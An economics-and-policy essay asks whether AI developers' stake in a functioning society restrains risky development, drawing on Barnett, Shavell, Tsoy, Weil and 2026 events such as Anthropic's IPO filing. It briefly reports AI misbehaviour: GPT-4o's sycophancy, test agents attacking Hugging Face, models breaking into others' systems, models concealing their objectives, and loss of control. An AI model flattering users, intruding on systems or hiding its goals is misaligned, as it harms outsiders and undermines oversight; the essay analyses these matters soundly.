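# Whether AI developers' interest in a functioning society restrains risky AI development

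## The claim that AI companies will not endanger the society they depend on

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers earn money mainly by selling the use of their models. Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot, and businesses pay according to how much text their software sends to and receives from a model. But Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising and builds the models into its existing products. Investors cover much of the cost of chips and data centres because they expect far larger sales later.

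All of this income depends on a functioning society. Subscribers need wages, business customers need customers of their own, companies need courts to enforce contracts, and shares have value only while someone can buy them. Many people conclude that frontier developers will not seriously damage the society they sell to, and that governments therefore have less to prevent than warnings about AI suggest. Others think this argument misunderstands the developers' incentives.

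Risky development here means training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it when doing so adds to the chance of large-scale harm and the developer could have waited or made the model safer. The dispute is about whether developers will take these precautions when they hurt the business, since few people doubt that a company will take precautions that don't.

### Three arguments for restraint

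People who make the claim tend to run together three different arguments.

One argument is that an AI company with millions of paying customers would lose them if the economy collapsed, so it has a reason to prevent a collapse. Much of the argument's appeal is that it does not require anyone at the company to be wise or kind, since even a purely greedy management would protect its market. But the company depends on society as a whole, and it can hurt a great many people without noticeably reducing its sales.

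Another argument is that unsafe products do not sell. At a press event in Paris covered by Fortune (2023), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He compared worrying about the safety of future AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. His remark leaves out what would make a company stop. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan includes regulation as well as markets. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes him as saying that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". According to a summary by Austin ML Journal Club (2025) of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, market incentives can line up with safety in aviation and self-driving cars because people can trace a harm to the company that caused it and the law makes that company pay. Social media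 is the opposite case. Narayanan's version of the argument therefore depends on traceable harms and legal liability, and whether AI will resemble aircraft or social media in these respects is an open question.

The claim also depends on a forecast of slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's large economic effects to take decades and consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent. Someone who expects much faster change will have less confidence in markets and regulators that learn from accidents.

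*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the market argument with two cases. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the page attributes them to flaws in a flight control system that Boeing's management knew about and played down. Boeing's case comes from aviation, the industry that is supposed to be the good example. Both companies remain giants in competitive industries, even after enormous settlements. Two scandals cannot show that cutting corners is profitable on average, but they do show that a company can cut corners and stay in business for a long time.

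Another argument is that the people who run these companies have a personal reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because they and their families would die too. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, makes a similar argument about humanity as a whole. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he says that if p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity or civilisation, is really high, all of humanity will at some point unite to prevent it, which gives the danger a "self-modulating aspect". His argument does not predict what any one company will do, and it works only if the danger becomes apparent in time.

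LeCun's view has the same weakness. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an argument LeCun had online, thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people will get and how reliably an institution like Meta would stop once warned. The commenter also pointed out that "we will see the threat and stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat". Anyone who believes that developers will see the threat and stop ought to want good measurements of risk, and institutions able to slow development when those measurements show danger.

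### Externalities

Critics of the claim usually invoke the economic concept of an externality, which is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. For example, a restaurant owner might save £2,000 a year by leaving a filter out of the kitchen vent, so that the ten flats above smell of frying oil. If each household would pay £600 a year to be rid of the smell, the filter is worth £6,000 a year to the tenants and should be fitted. But the owner leaves it out, because he would pay for it and the tenants would get the benefit.

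If the owner moves into one of the flats, he smells the oil too. His private share of harm, the fraction of the total harm that falls on the decision-maker, is then a tenth. He still leaves the filter out, because the £600 of harm he bears is less than the £2,000 the filter costs. He would fit it only if his share were more than a third. Similarly, the fact that AI executives live in the society they might harm doesn't settle whether they will take precautions. That also depends on how their share of the harm compares with what they would give up by taking precautions.

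### Barnett's case for the claim

Matthew Barnett put the claim in its strongest form on 11 May 2025, in a comment on Nate Sharpe's forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). Sharpe had argued that humanity should hold off on building artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that matches the smartest humans in nearly every domain, can pursue a task for over a month, and runs much faster and more cheaply than they do. He thought companies were caught in a race, where the reward for arriving earlier makes each go faster than it would alone. He wrote that everyone might privately agree this was madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while the others surge ahead.

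Barnett denied that the companies are in any such trap. He began with a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a single planner decides how far to push AI. More speed permanently raises the growth of consumption and also raises the chance of extinction. The planner speeds up until the gain from a little more speed equals the loss from the added risk, and goes no further. (Jones actually models a yes-or-no decision about stopping, as Barnett notes; the argument is the same either way.)

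Barnett argued that real companies' incentives are close to the planner's. Extinction would kill the engineers and investors along with everybody else, so they cannot push the harm onto outsiders as a factory does when it dumps waste into a river. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, go to people in general and not just to the company that finishes first. And the companies hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophe would wipe out. In a comment under Sharpe's post, Barnett wrote that "each lab's private calculus already contains a big slice of the social calculus." He attributes the apparent race to disagreements about facts and values. Companies differ over how much growth is worth and how steeply risk rises with capability, and each sets its pace accordingly.

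Suppose a project brings the world benefits worth *B* and adds a probability *p* of a disaster that would do harm worth *H*. The world comes out ahead if *B* > *pH*. A developer that collects a share *b* of the benefits and bears a share *h* of the harm goes ahead if *bB* > *hpH*. When *b* and *h* are equal, they cancel, so the developer goes ahead exactly when the world would come out ahead, however small the shares are. Pointing out that a company would bear only a small share of a global disaster therefore does not refute Barnett if the company also collects an equally small share of the gains.

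When *b* is larger than *h*, a developer can gain from a project whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. For example, a developer that collects 2% of the benefits and bears 1% of the harm will approve projects whose expected harm is up to twice their benefit. The restaurant owner is an extreme case because he keeps all of the saving and bears only a tenth of the harm from the oil.

Barnett's argument therefore needs the rewards to spread as widely as the harm. This is its weakest premise because, as Carl Shulman objected in the same thread, profit and power go to whoever is ahead. Barnett later granted that competition makes companies take more risk than they otherwise would, but he held that the effect is too weak to show that AI research is going much faster than would be best for society. He proposed testing this by looking at what the companies lobby for. The model he borrowed from Jones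 cannot be used to measure the effect of competition, because it has a single planner and no rival companies.

Barnett co-founded the AI company Mechanize and acknowledges that he stands to profit from his position. He says he has argued against the case for AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company.

### Four kinds of harm

The comment under Sharpe's post is about extinction, but most of the ways AI could go wrong would not cause extinction. How much a harm also hurts the developer depends on who is harmed.

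AI companies feel the consequences of harm soonest when it affects their customers. If a coding assistant deletes a client's database, the client knows what happened and which company's product did it, and can cancel the contract the same day.

Harm to outsiders is different because outsiders never bought anything and so cannot stop buying it. Someone whose savings a criminal steals with a model's help is in this position, and so is a hospital that an attacker shuts down with one. Volkswagen's buyers got a car that ran well, while other people breathed the exhaust. (The passengers on the 737 MAX fall somewhere in between, since airlines choose the aircraft.)

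A third kind is harm to the whole economy, such as a long failure of payment systems or mass job losses that cut spending everywhere. This harm lowers the developer's sales and share price, but it also hurts every other business, and the developer bears only its own part of the loss.

The last case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. The worst outcome is human extinction. Nobody at the company would be safe, and no customer or court could respond afterwards.

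The three arguments apply to different kinds of harm. The point about unsafe products covers harm to customers, dependence on a working society covers harm to the whole economy, and the shared danger of death covers extinction. None of them covers harm to outsiders, which affects the company only through lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. A disaster could kill a very large number of people in one part of the world while leaving a developer's market and management intact. Someone can therefore accept everything Barnett says about extinction and still expect companies to be careless about harm to outsiders.

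### What has to be true for self-interest to work

For self-interest to stop a developer from taking a particular risky step, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The harm reaches the developer.
2. The people who decide expect it.
3. The harm they expect to bear outweighs what they gain by going ahead.
4. Their own restraint reduces the harm.

These are the terms of the inequality above, read more strictly. The share *h* has to be large enough. The probability *p* has to be the decision-makers' own estimate, accurate or not, and it counts only the risk that would go away if this one company held back. Since *h*, *p* and *H* are multiplied together, there is no restraint if the share or the probability is zero, however bad the disaster would be.

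Decision-makers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Sharpe's post collects statements from the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in January 2023 that the bad case is "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in October 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. In June 2023, according to Fortune, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Pichai's view is unclear. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) reports him as acknowledging that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high", but in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript he says that his optimism does not mean he thinks it is. These people have similar financial interests but disagreed about the danger. Expecting harm is also not enough to stop a company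 from developing AI. Amodei was running a company that was building the technology when he gave his estimate, and the company kept building it.

Unilateral restraint means slowing down or adding safeguards when rivals are not bound to do the same. If a rival will build a similar system a few months later, the company that stops gives up its whole gain and removes only part of the risk, perhaps a small part. A common rule that binds every competing developer at once would change this trade-off. In testimony to Canada's parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that the heads of AI companies believe they are a few years from building something that scares them. He said they want something to step in and defuse the race, but generally do not believe that anything can. This is Krueger's interpretation of what other people think. But if he is right about even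 one of them, a chief executive can expect to die in the disaster, care more about living than about profit, and still see no point in stopping alone.

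## What AI companies stand to lose, and what their customers punish

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States must first give the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, a prospectus called a Form S-1. The prospectus must list whatever could make the shares lose value, so Anthropic had to describe how an AI disaster would hurt its business.

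The risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages for the risks in its own share sale. A long list is weak evidence of worry, because shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk that the company left out, so lawyers leave out very little. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The list is more useful for its explanation of how harms would lead to financial losses.

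Anthropic is also unusual. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' money against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Other developers might list fewer losses, but most of the ones Anthropic lists would hurt them too.

### The losses Anthropic lists

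Some of the risks are harms to customers and outsiders that would also hurt the company. Its models might act against a user's intentions, for instance by breaking into someone else's computer systems. Criminals might use the models for hacking or to develop weapons. Anthropic says it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, and that failing to manage safety could damage its brand and financial results. It also tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledges that people inside it share this concern.

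Anthropic could lose money from industry-wide backlash even if its own models never hurt anyone. In a passage that Boston 25 News quotes, the company warns that a serious incident with any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

Backlash gives each developer a stronger reason to want its rivals to be careful than to be careful itself. Suppose one of three equal-sized companies causes an accident, and each of the three loses $10 billion in sales as a result. The company at fault bears only a third of the industry's loss, which doesn't include the victims' losses. Losing $10 billion may be enough to make it spend money on prevention, but it doesn't fall behind its rivals, because they have lost just as much. And a developer that spends an extra year on testing can still lose its market because of another company's accident. Anthropic concedes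 part of this. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it warns that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach cannot remove.

Anthropic's large customers can hurt it much more directly. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two customers, whom Anthropic does not name, each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 no single customer supplied more than 10%, but the five largest together supplied about a quarter. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts revenue for those months at $33.24 billion, so the five paid about $8.3 billion, or nearly $1.7 billion each on average. A customer of that size can pressure the company without a court or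 a regulator by threatening to leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

Switching AI suppliers is harder in practice than in theory. Zapier, which sells automation software, polled 500 American executives earlier in 2026 and concluded from their answers that 47% of businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Customers that dependent on a supplier will tolerate a lot before they switch.

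Customers will also resent any interruption, including one the supplier makes for safety. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone, and that customers who had not prepared had to scramble. A developer that withdrew a model because it might hurt other people would disrupt its customers in the same way.

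### Fixed bills

Anthropic rents most of the computing power it uses and has committed to much of it years ahead. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report based on Reuters, puts the commitments at no less than $518 billion over ten years. For about 80% of that, Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. In an amended prospectus a week later, the company gave a larger total of about $895.4 billion as of 30 September, which covers both purchases and leases, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

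Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for the use of its chips. Anthropic expects all the capacity to be running in December 2026, when the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX is also a customer and competitor of Anthropic.

The revenue to pay for these commitments is much less certain, because it depends on how much customers use the models. Of the total, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, and four quarters at that level would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due.

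Anthropic could still survive a delay of some months in training a new model, though it would be expensive. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the coming year's payments almost twice, and it has since raised tens of billions more from the share sale. It could also keep selling its existing models during the delay. A long fall in sales would be worse, because the payments go on for years.

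Anthropic must pay for the computers it has committed to even if customers leave. This gives it a reason to be cautious, because an accident could drive customers away, and a reason to move fast, because customers could also leave for a competitor's better model.

### Reasons to hurry

Anthropic says in the prospectus that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models. Its third quarter suggests how falling behind can affect revenue. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter, which almost any other company would celebrate, but the newsletter thezvi treats it as a disappointment. It mainly blames model quality, saying that people disliked several releases of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's main model lines, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. It also cites data retention problems with another Anthropic model and claims that usage dips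 at that time of year. The newsletter expects a strong fourth quarter because a better Opus has come out.

This is one commentator's reading of one quarter, so it is limited evidence. If it is even roughly right, customers punish a company for a weak model within months. A catastrophe might destroy the company, but it might also never happen, or happen to someone else first.

thezvi also describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. On its reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Yet the same process takes up a good part of the risk factors. Anthropic warns that AI could advance beyond its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, and that a flaw could pass from one model to the next and be hard to find. Claude, its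 main family of models, increasingly does the company's safety research as well. Anthropic adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline as a result. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

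Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic will not give in to this pressure. In a message on the first day of trading, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control. Ordinary shareholders could not easily force him to break that promise, since the founders keep 50.1% of the votes. However, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but will not otherwise slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Amodei made his promise on a day when the shares opened about 34% above the offer price, and Anthropic had not yet had to give up anything to keep it.

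That jump came after Anthropic had told investors about the risk of extinction, but this doesn't mean they thought the danger was small. As thezvi jokes, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if it kills everyone. Nobody can make money by correctly predicting extinction, so a share price is a poor measure of how likely it is. Investors have much more reason to look at sales growth.

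### Why buyers pay for their own safety

Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, which suggests that at least some buyers will pay for it. But safety can mean several things. A bank wants an AI model that does not invent account balances or leak customers' data. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack another bank.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out mathematically how much safety a market produces when one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When that happens, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider pays nothing.

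The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency decides how much training to add for its own chatbot, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is

*c* = *a* + *s*/*N*^*β*

Here *a* is what the cost would be with a perfectly trained chatbot, *s* is how heavily accidents weigh on the agency, *N* is the amount of safety training, and *β* is how quickly training reduces accidents. The training comes from both sides:

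*N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*

The agency contributes *k* examples and the provider contributes *n*. The provider's examples count for less (*ρ* is between 0 and 1) because they fit each agency's work less well than the agency's own examples do, but they help all the agencies at once.

The provider earns money from safety only through the fee. A chatbot that causes fewer accidents is worth more to an agency, so the provider can charge more for it. How much more depends on the provider's bargaining power, *φ*. With a flat subscription, *φ* is the fraction of the agency's gain that the provider keeps.

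The provider does less training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because it pays the whole cost and keeps only a share *φ* of the gain. Under a flat subscription, as long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider does *φ*^(1/(1−*ρ*)) times the profit-maximising amount. If *φ* and *ρ* are both one half, it does a quarter of that amount.

The chatbots remain as safe in this case because the agencies make up the whole difference, but each agency wastefully pays for training that the provider could have done once for all of them. Tsoy also finds that competition generally makes the agencies more careful than would be best for their combined profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. Very strong competition can have the opposite effect by leaving them too little profit to spend on safety. This supports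 the argument that unsafe products do not sell. Although the provider suffers no direct loss from an accident, it has a financial reason to prevent some of them.

But the reason depends entirely on *s*, what accidents cost the buyer. Tsoy does not model harm to outsiders, but the reasoning extends easily. If a fraudster uses the same AI model to empty a stranger's bank account, the travel agency loses nothing, so that kind of harm adds nothing to *s*. If *s* is zero, the agency's cost is just *a*, however much training anybody does. No agency will then pay for the training, and the provider cannot recover the cost of training by raising the fee.

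Real buyers care somewhat more about harm to outsiders. Some have principles, and some would worry about the publicity if their supplier's model helped to shut down a hospital. A buyer might also fear that a scandal would lead a government to shut the supplier down. Each of these concerns adds a little of the harm to outsiders to *s*, and the law can add much more. In Tsoy's model, bigger fines for accidents lead to more safety training, and so does a legal minimum, although an overly strict minimum can drive the provider out of the market.

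Tsoy's model is theoretical and uses no data on what AI companies spend. It covers only fairly small errors and leaves out catastrophic risk. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI model less useful. If the training made a chatbot refuse reasonable requests, customers would have a reason to prefer less of it, and the provider's incentive to do it would be weaker than the formulas imply.

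### A flattering chatbot and an undressing one

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT began to flatter people. Users posted screenshots in which it praised absurd business ideas or congratulated someone for stopping their medication. Sam Altman admitted within two days that the model had become too sycophantic, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the old version. Its users had complained, but no regulator had forced it to act.

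Users had also helped to cause the problem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because users in small trials seemed to like it. Market pressure led the company to correct the fault quickly once it became embarrassing, but the company's attention to what customers liked had also contributed to the release.

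Grok's case was different because the harm fell mostly on people who had not asked it for anything. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs inside the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Some victims used X themselves, but leaving it would not have stopped anyone from making the pictures.

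On 9 January 2026 X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, so people could still pay to have Grok edit images of real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day X said it would stop Grok from making these edits for all users, including subscribers.

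GPT-4o's users got OpenAI to start reversing its change in three days, while the people in Grok's pictures waited more than two weeks and needed several governments to intervene. Two cases prove little, and these differ in other ways. Musk's company may have been less willing to back down than Altman's, and restoring an old model is easier than blocking one use of a feature that people are paying for. But customer pressure fairly clearly favored a fix at OpenAI and worked against one at xAI, because ChatGPT's users wanted the flattery to stop and many of Grok's users wanted the pictures.

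Grok was probably also an easy case for governments. Anyone could see the pictures, the victims knew they were victims, and nobody doubted which product had made them. By contrast, a person who loses money to a fraud that an AI model helped plan may never learn that a model was involved.

### OpenAI's sales after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack was more serious than flattery, and the direct victim was again an outsider.

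OpenAI's revenue seems to have grown quickly afterwards. In mid-August, The Business Times reported that its revenue run rate had passed US$40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). At the end of September, Axios reported that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Both measures scale recent income up to a year.

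These figures are poor evidence of what customers thought of the attack. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two reports may not count the same things. Both date from after July, so they cannot show whether sales dipped in the first weeks. Revenue can also grow while some customers leave, if the rest use more.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps a little. If business customers had left OpenAI for Anthropic, which advertises its safety, Anthropic should have gained ground in the third quarter, but thezvi says that it struggled relative to OpenAI. However, Anthropic had safety problems too, since its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI also began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, and a better model could easily hide a loss of trust, so OpenAI might have grown faster still without the attack. The figures suggest that any business OpenAI lost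 over the attack was less than the new model brought in.

### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits

Customers sometimes punish a company for being careful. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", in effect a danger to national security.

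Anthropic challenged the designation in court. According to Nolan, a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Most of the people whom Anthropic's limits would protect from surveillance are not party to the contract. They do not pay Anthropic for the protection, and the government that would have paid for the unrestricted model took its business away. The dispute is therefore evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for the sake of people who are not its customers. Anthropic could also lose other business. It warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and says that other customers may delay their purchases, decide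 not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

So far the damage has not stopped Anthropic from growing. Its quarterly revenue reached $16.96 billion after more than half a year of the dispute, although nobody outside the company can tell how much higher it would have been with the government as a customer. Anthropic could afford to refuse because businesses were buying so much from it. A developer that depended on the Pentagon for a large part of its income would have lost much more by refusing.

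## How much of a disaster's cost would fall on the company

A company that cares only about money spends on safety until one more dollar saves it just one dollar of expected loss. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives a simple economic model of this decision. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and an accident that would do harm *H* then happens with probability *p*(*x*). The probability falls as the company spends more, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total cost to everybody is

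*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

which is lowest when

−*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1

Here *p*′(*x*) is how much one more dollar of care changes the probability, so the left side is the expected harm that the last dollar prevents. A company that had to pay for all the harm would choose this level of care even if it had no concern for other people.

But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If its assets *y* are less than *H*, it ignores the harm above *y* and stops spending when −*p*′(*x*)*y* = 1. It spends less in total because each reduction in the probability saves it less.

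For example, suppose a company worth $1 trillion might cause a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion. A $5 billion safeguard would cut the probability by 0.1 percentage points, preventing $20 billion of expected harm, four times its cost. But the company can lose only $1 trillion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by just $1 billion, and it doesn't buy the safeguard. The company would bear a twentieth of the harm, and it would have to bear more than a quarter for the safeguard to be worth buying.

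These numbers are invented, but the company's size is realistic. Anthropic was worth over $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A company that size would save $2 billion by buying the safeguard, which is still too little to justify the price, but it would buy the safeguard for $500 million. If courts made the company pay for all the harm it caused, it would take full account of any accident that cost less than the company is worth. Harm beyond that amount would cost it nothing more, so it would have no financial reason to pay for anything that would only reduce a $20 trillion disaster to a $2 trillion one.

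### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

Shavell calls a company judgment-proof if it cannot fully pay for the harm it causes. The threat of being sued for more than it can pay does not deter it further, just as someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 lawsuit like a $30,000 one. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility weighs its profits against a possible loss of only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk to society, and then spend too little on running it safely.

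A "judgment-proof" company, one that could not pay for all the harm it might cause, has less reason to be careful. How much less depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it is liable only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to be careful.

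Suppose the $5 billion safeguard lowers the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.9%, and courts treat it as the minimum a careful company would do. Under strict liability, buying it lowers the company's expected damages from $10 billion to $9 billion. Under negligence, buying it lowers them from $10 billion to zero, because a company that took proper care owes nothing, so the safeguard is clearly worth its price.

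This supports the view that self-interest restrains companies, but only with the help of courts. The courts would have to know about the safeguard, and the victims would have to prove that the company should have bought it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that courts in practice mostly compare a company with the best practices of its industry. If no AI company has bought the safeguard, a court may find that none of them was negligent. The negligence rule also doesn't make a careful company liable for the remaining 0.9% chance of disaster, so the company can ignore that $180 billion of expected harm when it decides whether to train the model at all.

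The possibility of bankruptcy also has a small effect in the other direction. It slightly lowers the effective cost of care, because a company bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. Trout notes that this matters little when accidents are unlikely. A 1% chance of disaster lowers the effective cost of a safeguard by about 1%.

### Could an AI company pay?

Trout asks which AI companies a $20 billion bill would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because it was unclear whether investors would rescue them or pull out. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and so has an interest in the subject, although it did not pay for the research.

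Trout's figures for the start-ups are out of date. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but the company now has more than twice that in cash and short-term investments. It could pay $20 billion and stay in business. Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay damages is not the main reason to expect the largest developers to take too little care.

That conclusion depends on how much the disaster costs. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, not because a catastrophe would cost that much. No AI company could pay for a loss of $20 trillion. So the largest developers have a lot to fear from an accident that costs tens of billions, but they would bear a smaller share of the harm as the disaster gets bigger.

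Trout also suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is a gut feeling, but if it is right, the amount a company would have to pay is only part of the problem.

A company's owners also stand to lose more than victims could collect. Much of an AI company's price reflects expected future profits, which bankruptcy would take from the owners without turning them into cash for the victims. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this potential loss gives companies a motive to survive. If lawsuits are the most likely cause of bankruptcy, a company may take even more care than would be best for society. If poor profits are the more likely cause, it takes less care than the simple model predicts, because spending money on safety brings bankruptcy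 closer. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are more likely to fail from poor profits than from lawsuits.

A government bail-out would further reduce the owners' loss. Trout considers a bail-out increasingly plausible because American administrations of both parties have come to see the industry as critical to the economy and national security. However, a government that punishes the whole industry after a disaster is less likely to rescue it.

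### Weil's damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims, so he wants courts to award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, when an AI system does a smaller amount of harm that a company can pay for.

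Suppose the safeguard fixes a fault that has a 0.1% chance of causing the $20 trillion disaster and a 10% chance of causing a small accident, such as an AI agent breaking into one firm's computers. In the disaster, the company would lose its $1 trillion and other people would bear the remaining $19 trillion. A 0.1% chance of losing $19 trillion is an average loss of $19 billion. A court could therefore add $190 billion to the damages for the small accident, because a 10% chance of paying $190 billion also costs the company $19 billion on average. Together with the $1 billion it already saved, the safeguard now saves the company $20 billion, so the company buys it.

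In theory, this corrects the incentive completely, but it works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the fault had a 1% chance of causing the small accident, the court would have to add $1.9 trillion, which the company doesn't have. And if the catastrophe comes first, the court never gets to charge anything.

The company might also find a cheap way to prevent the small accident that leaves the large one just as likely. For instance, it could stop its agents from breaking into computers in the particular way that led to the last lawsuit. Weil agrees, in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning shots without doing much about catastrophes. He argues that punitive damages should therefore depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. A company would pay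 the most for accidents it can prevent only by also making a catastrophe less likely.

That is the right principle, but it would be hard for a court to apply. Somebody would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, the harm it would have done, and how far a given precaution would have reduced both risks. Experts' estimates of the chance of disaster differ by enormous factors. An error in that estimate would change the damages in proportion, so a court that thought the disaster ten times more likely would award ten times as much.

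American law would also have to change. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that victims now have to prove negligence and that the law greatly limits punitive damages. He wants strict liability for AI developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares them to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, who must pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done. But strict liability also gives up the sharp incentive that Shavell found in the negligence rule, so Weil needs the punitive damages to make up for what a judgment-proof company would never pay.

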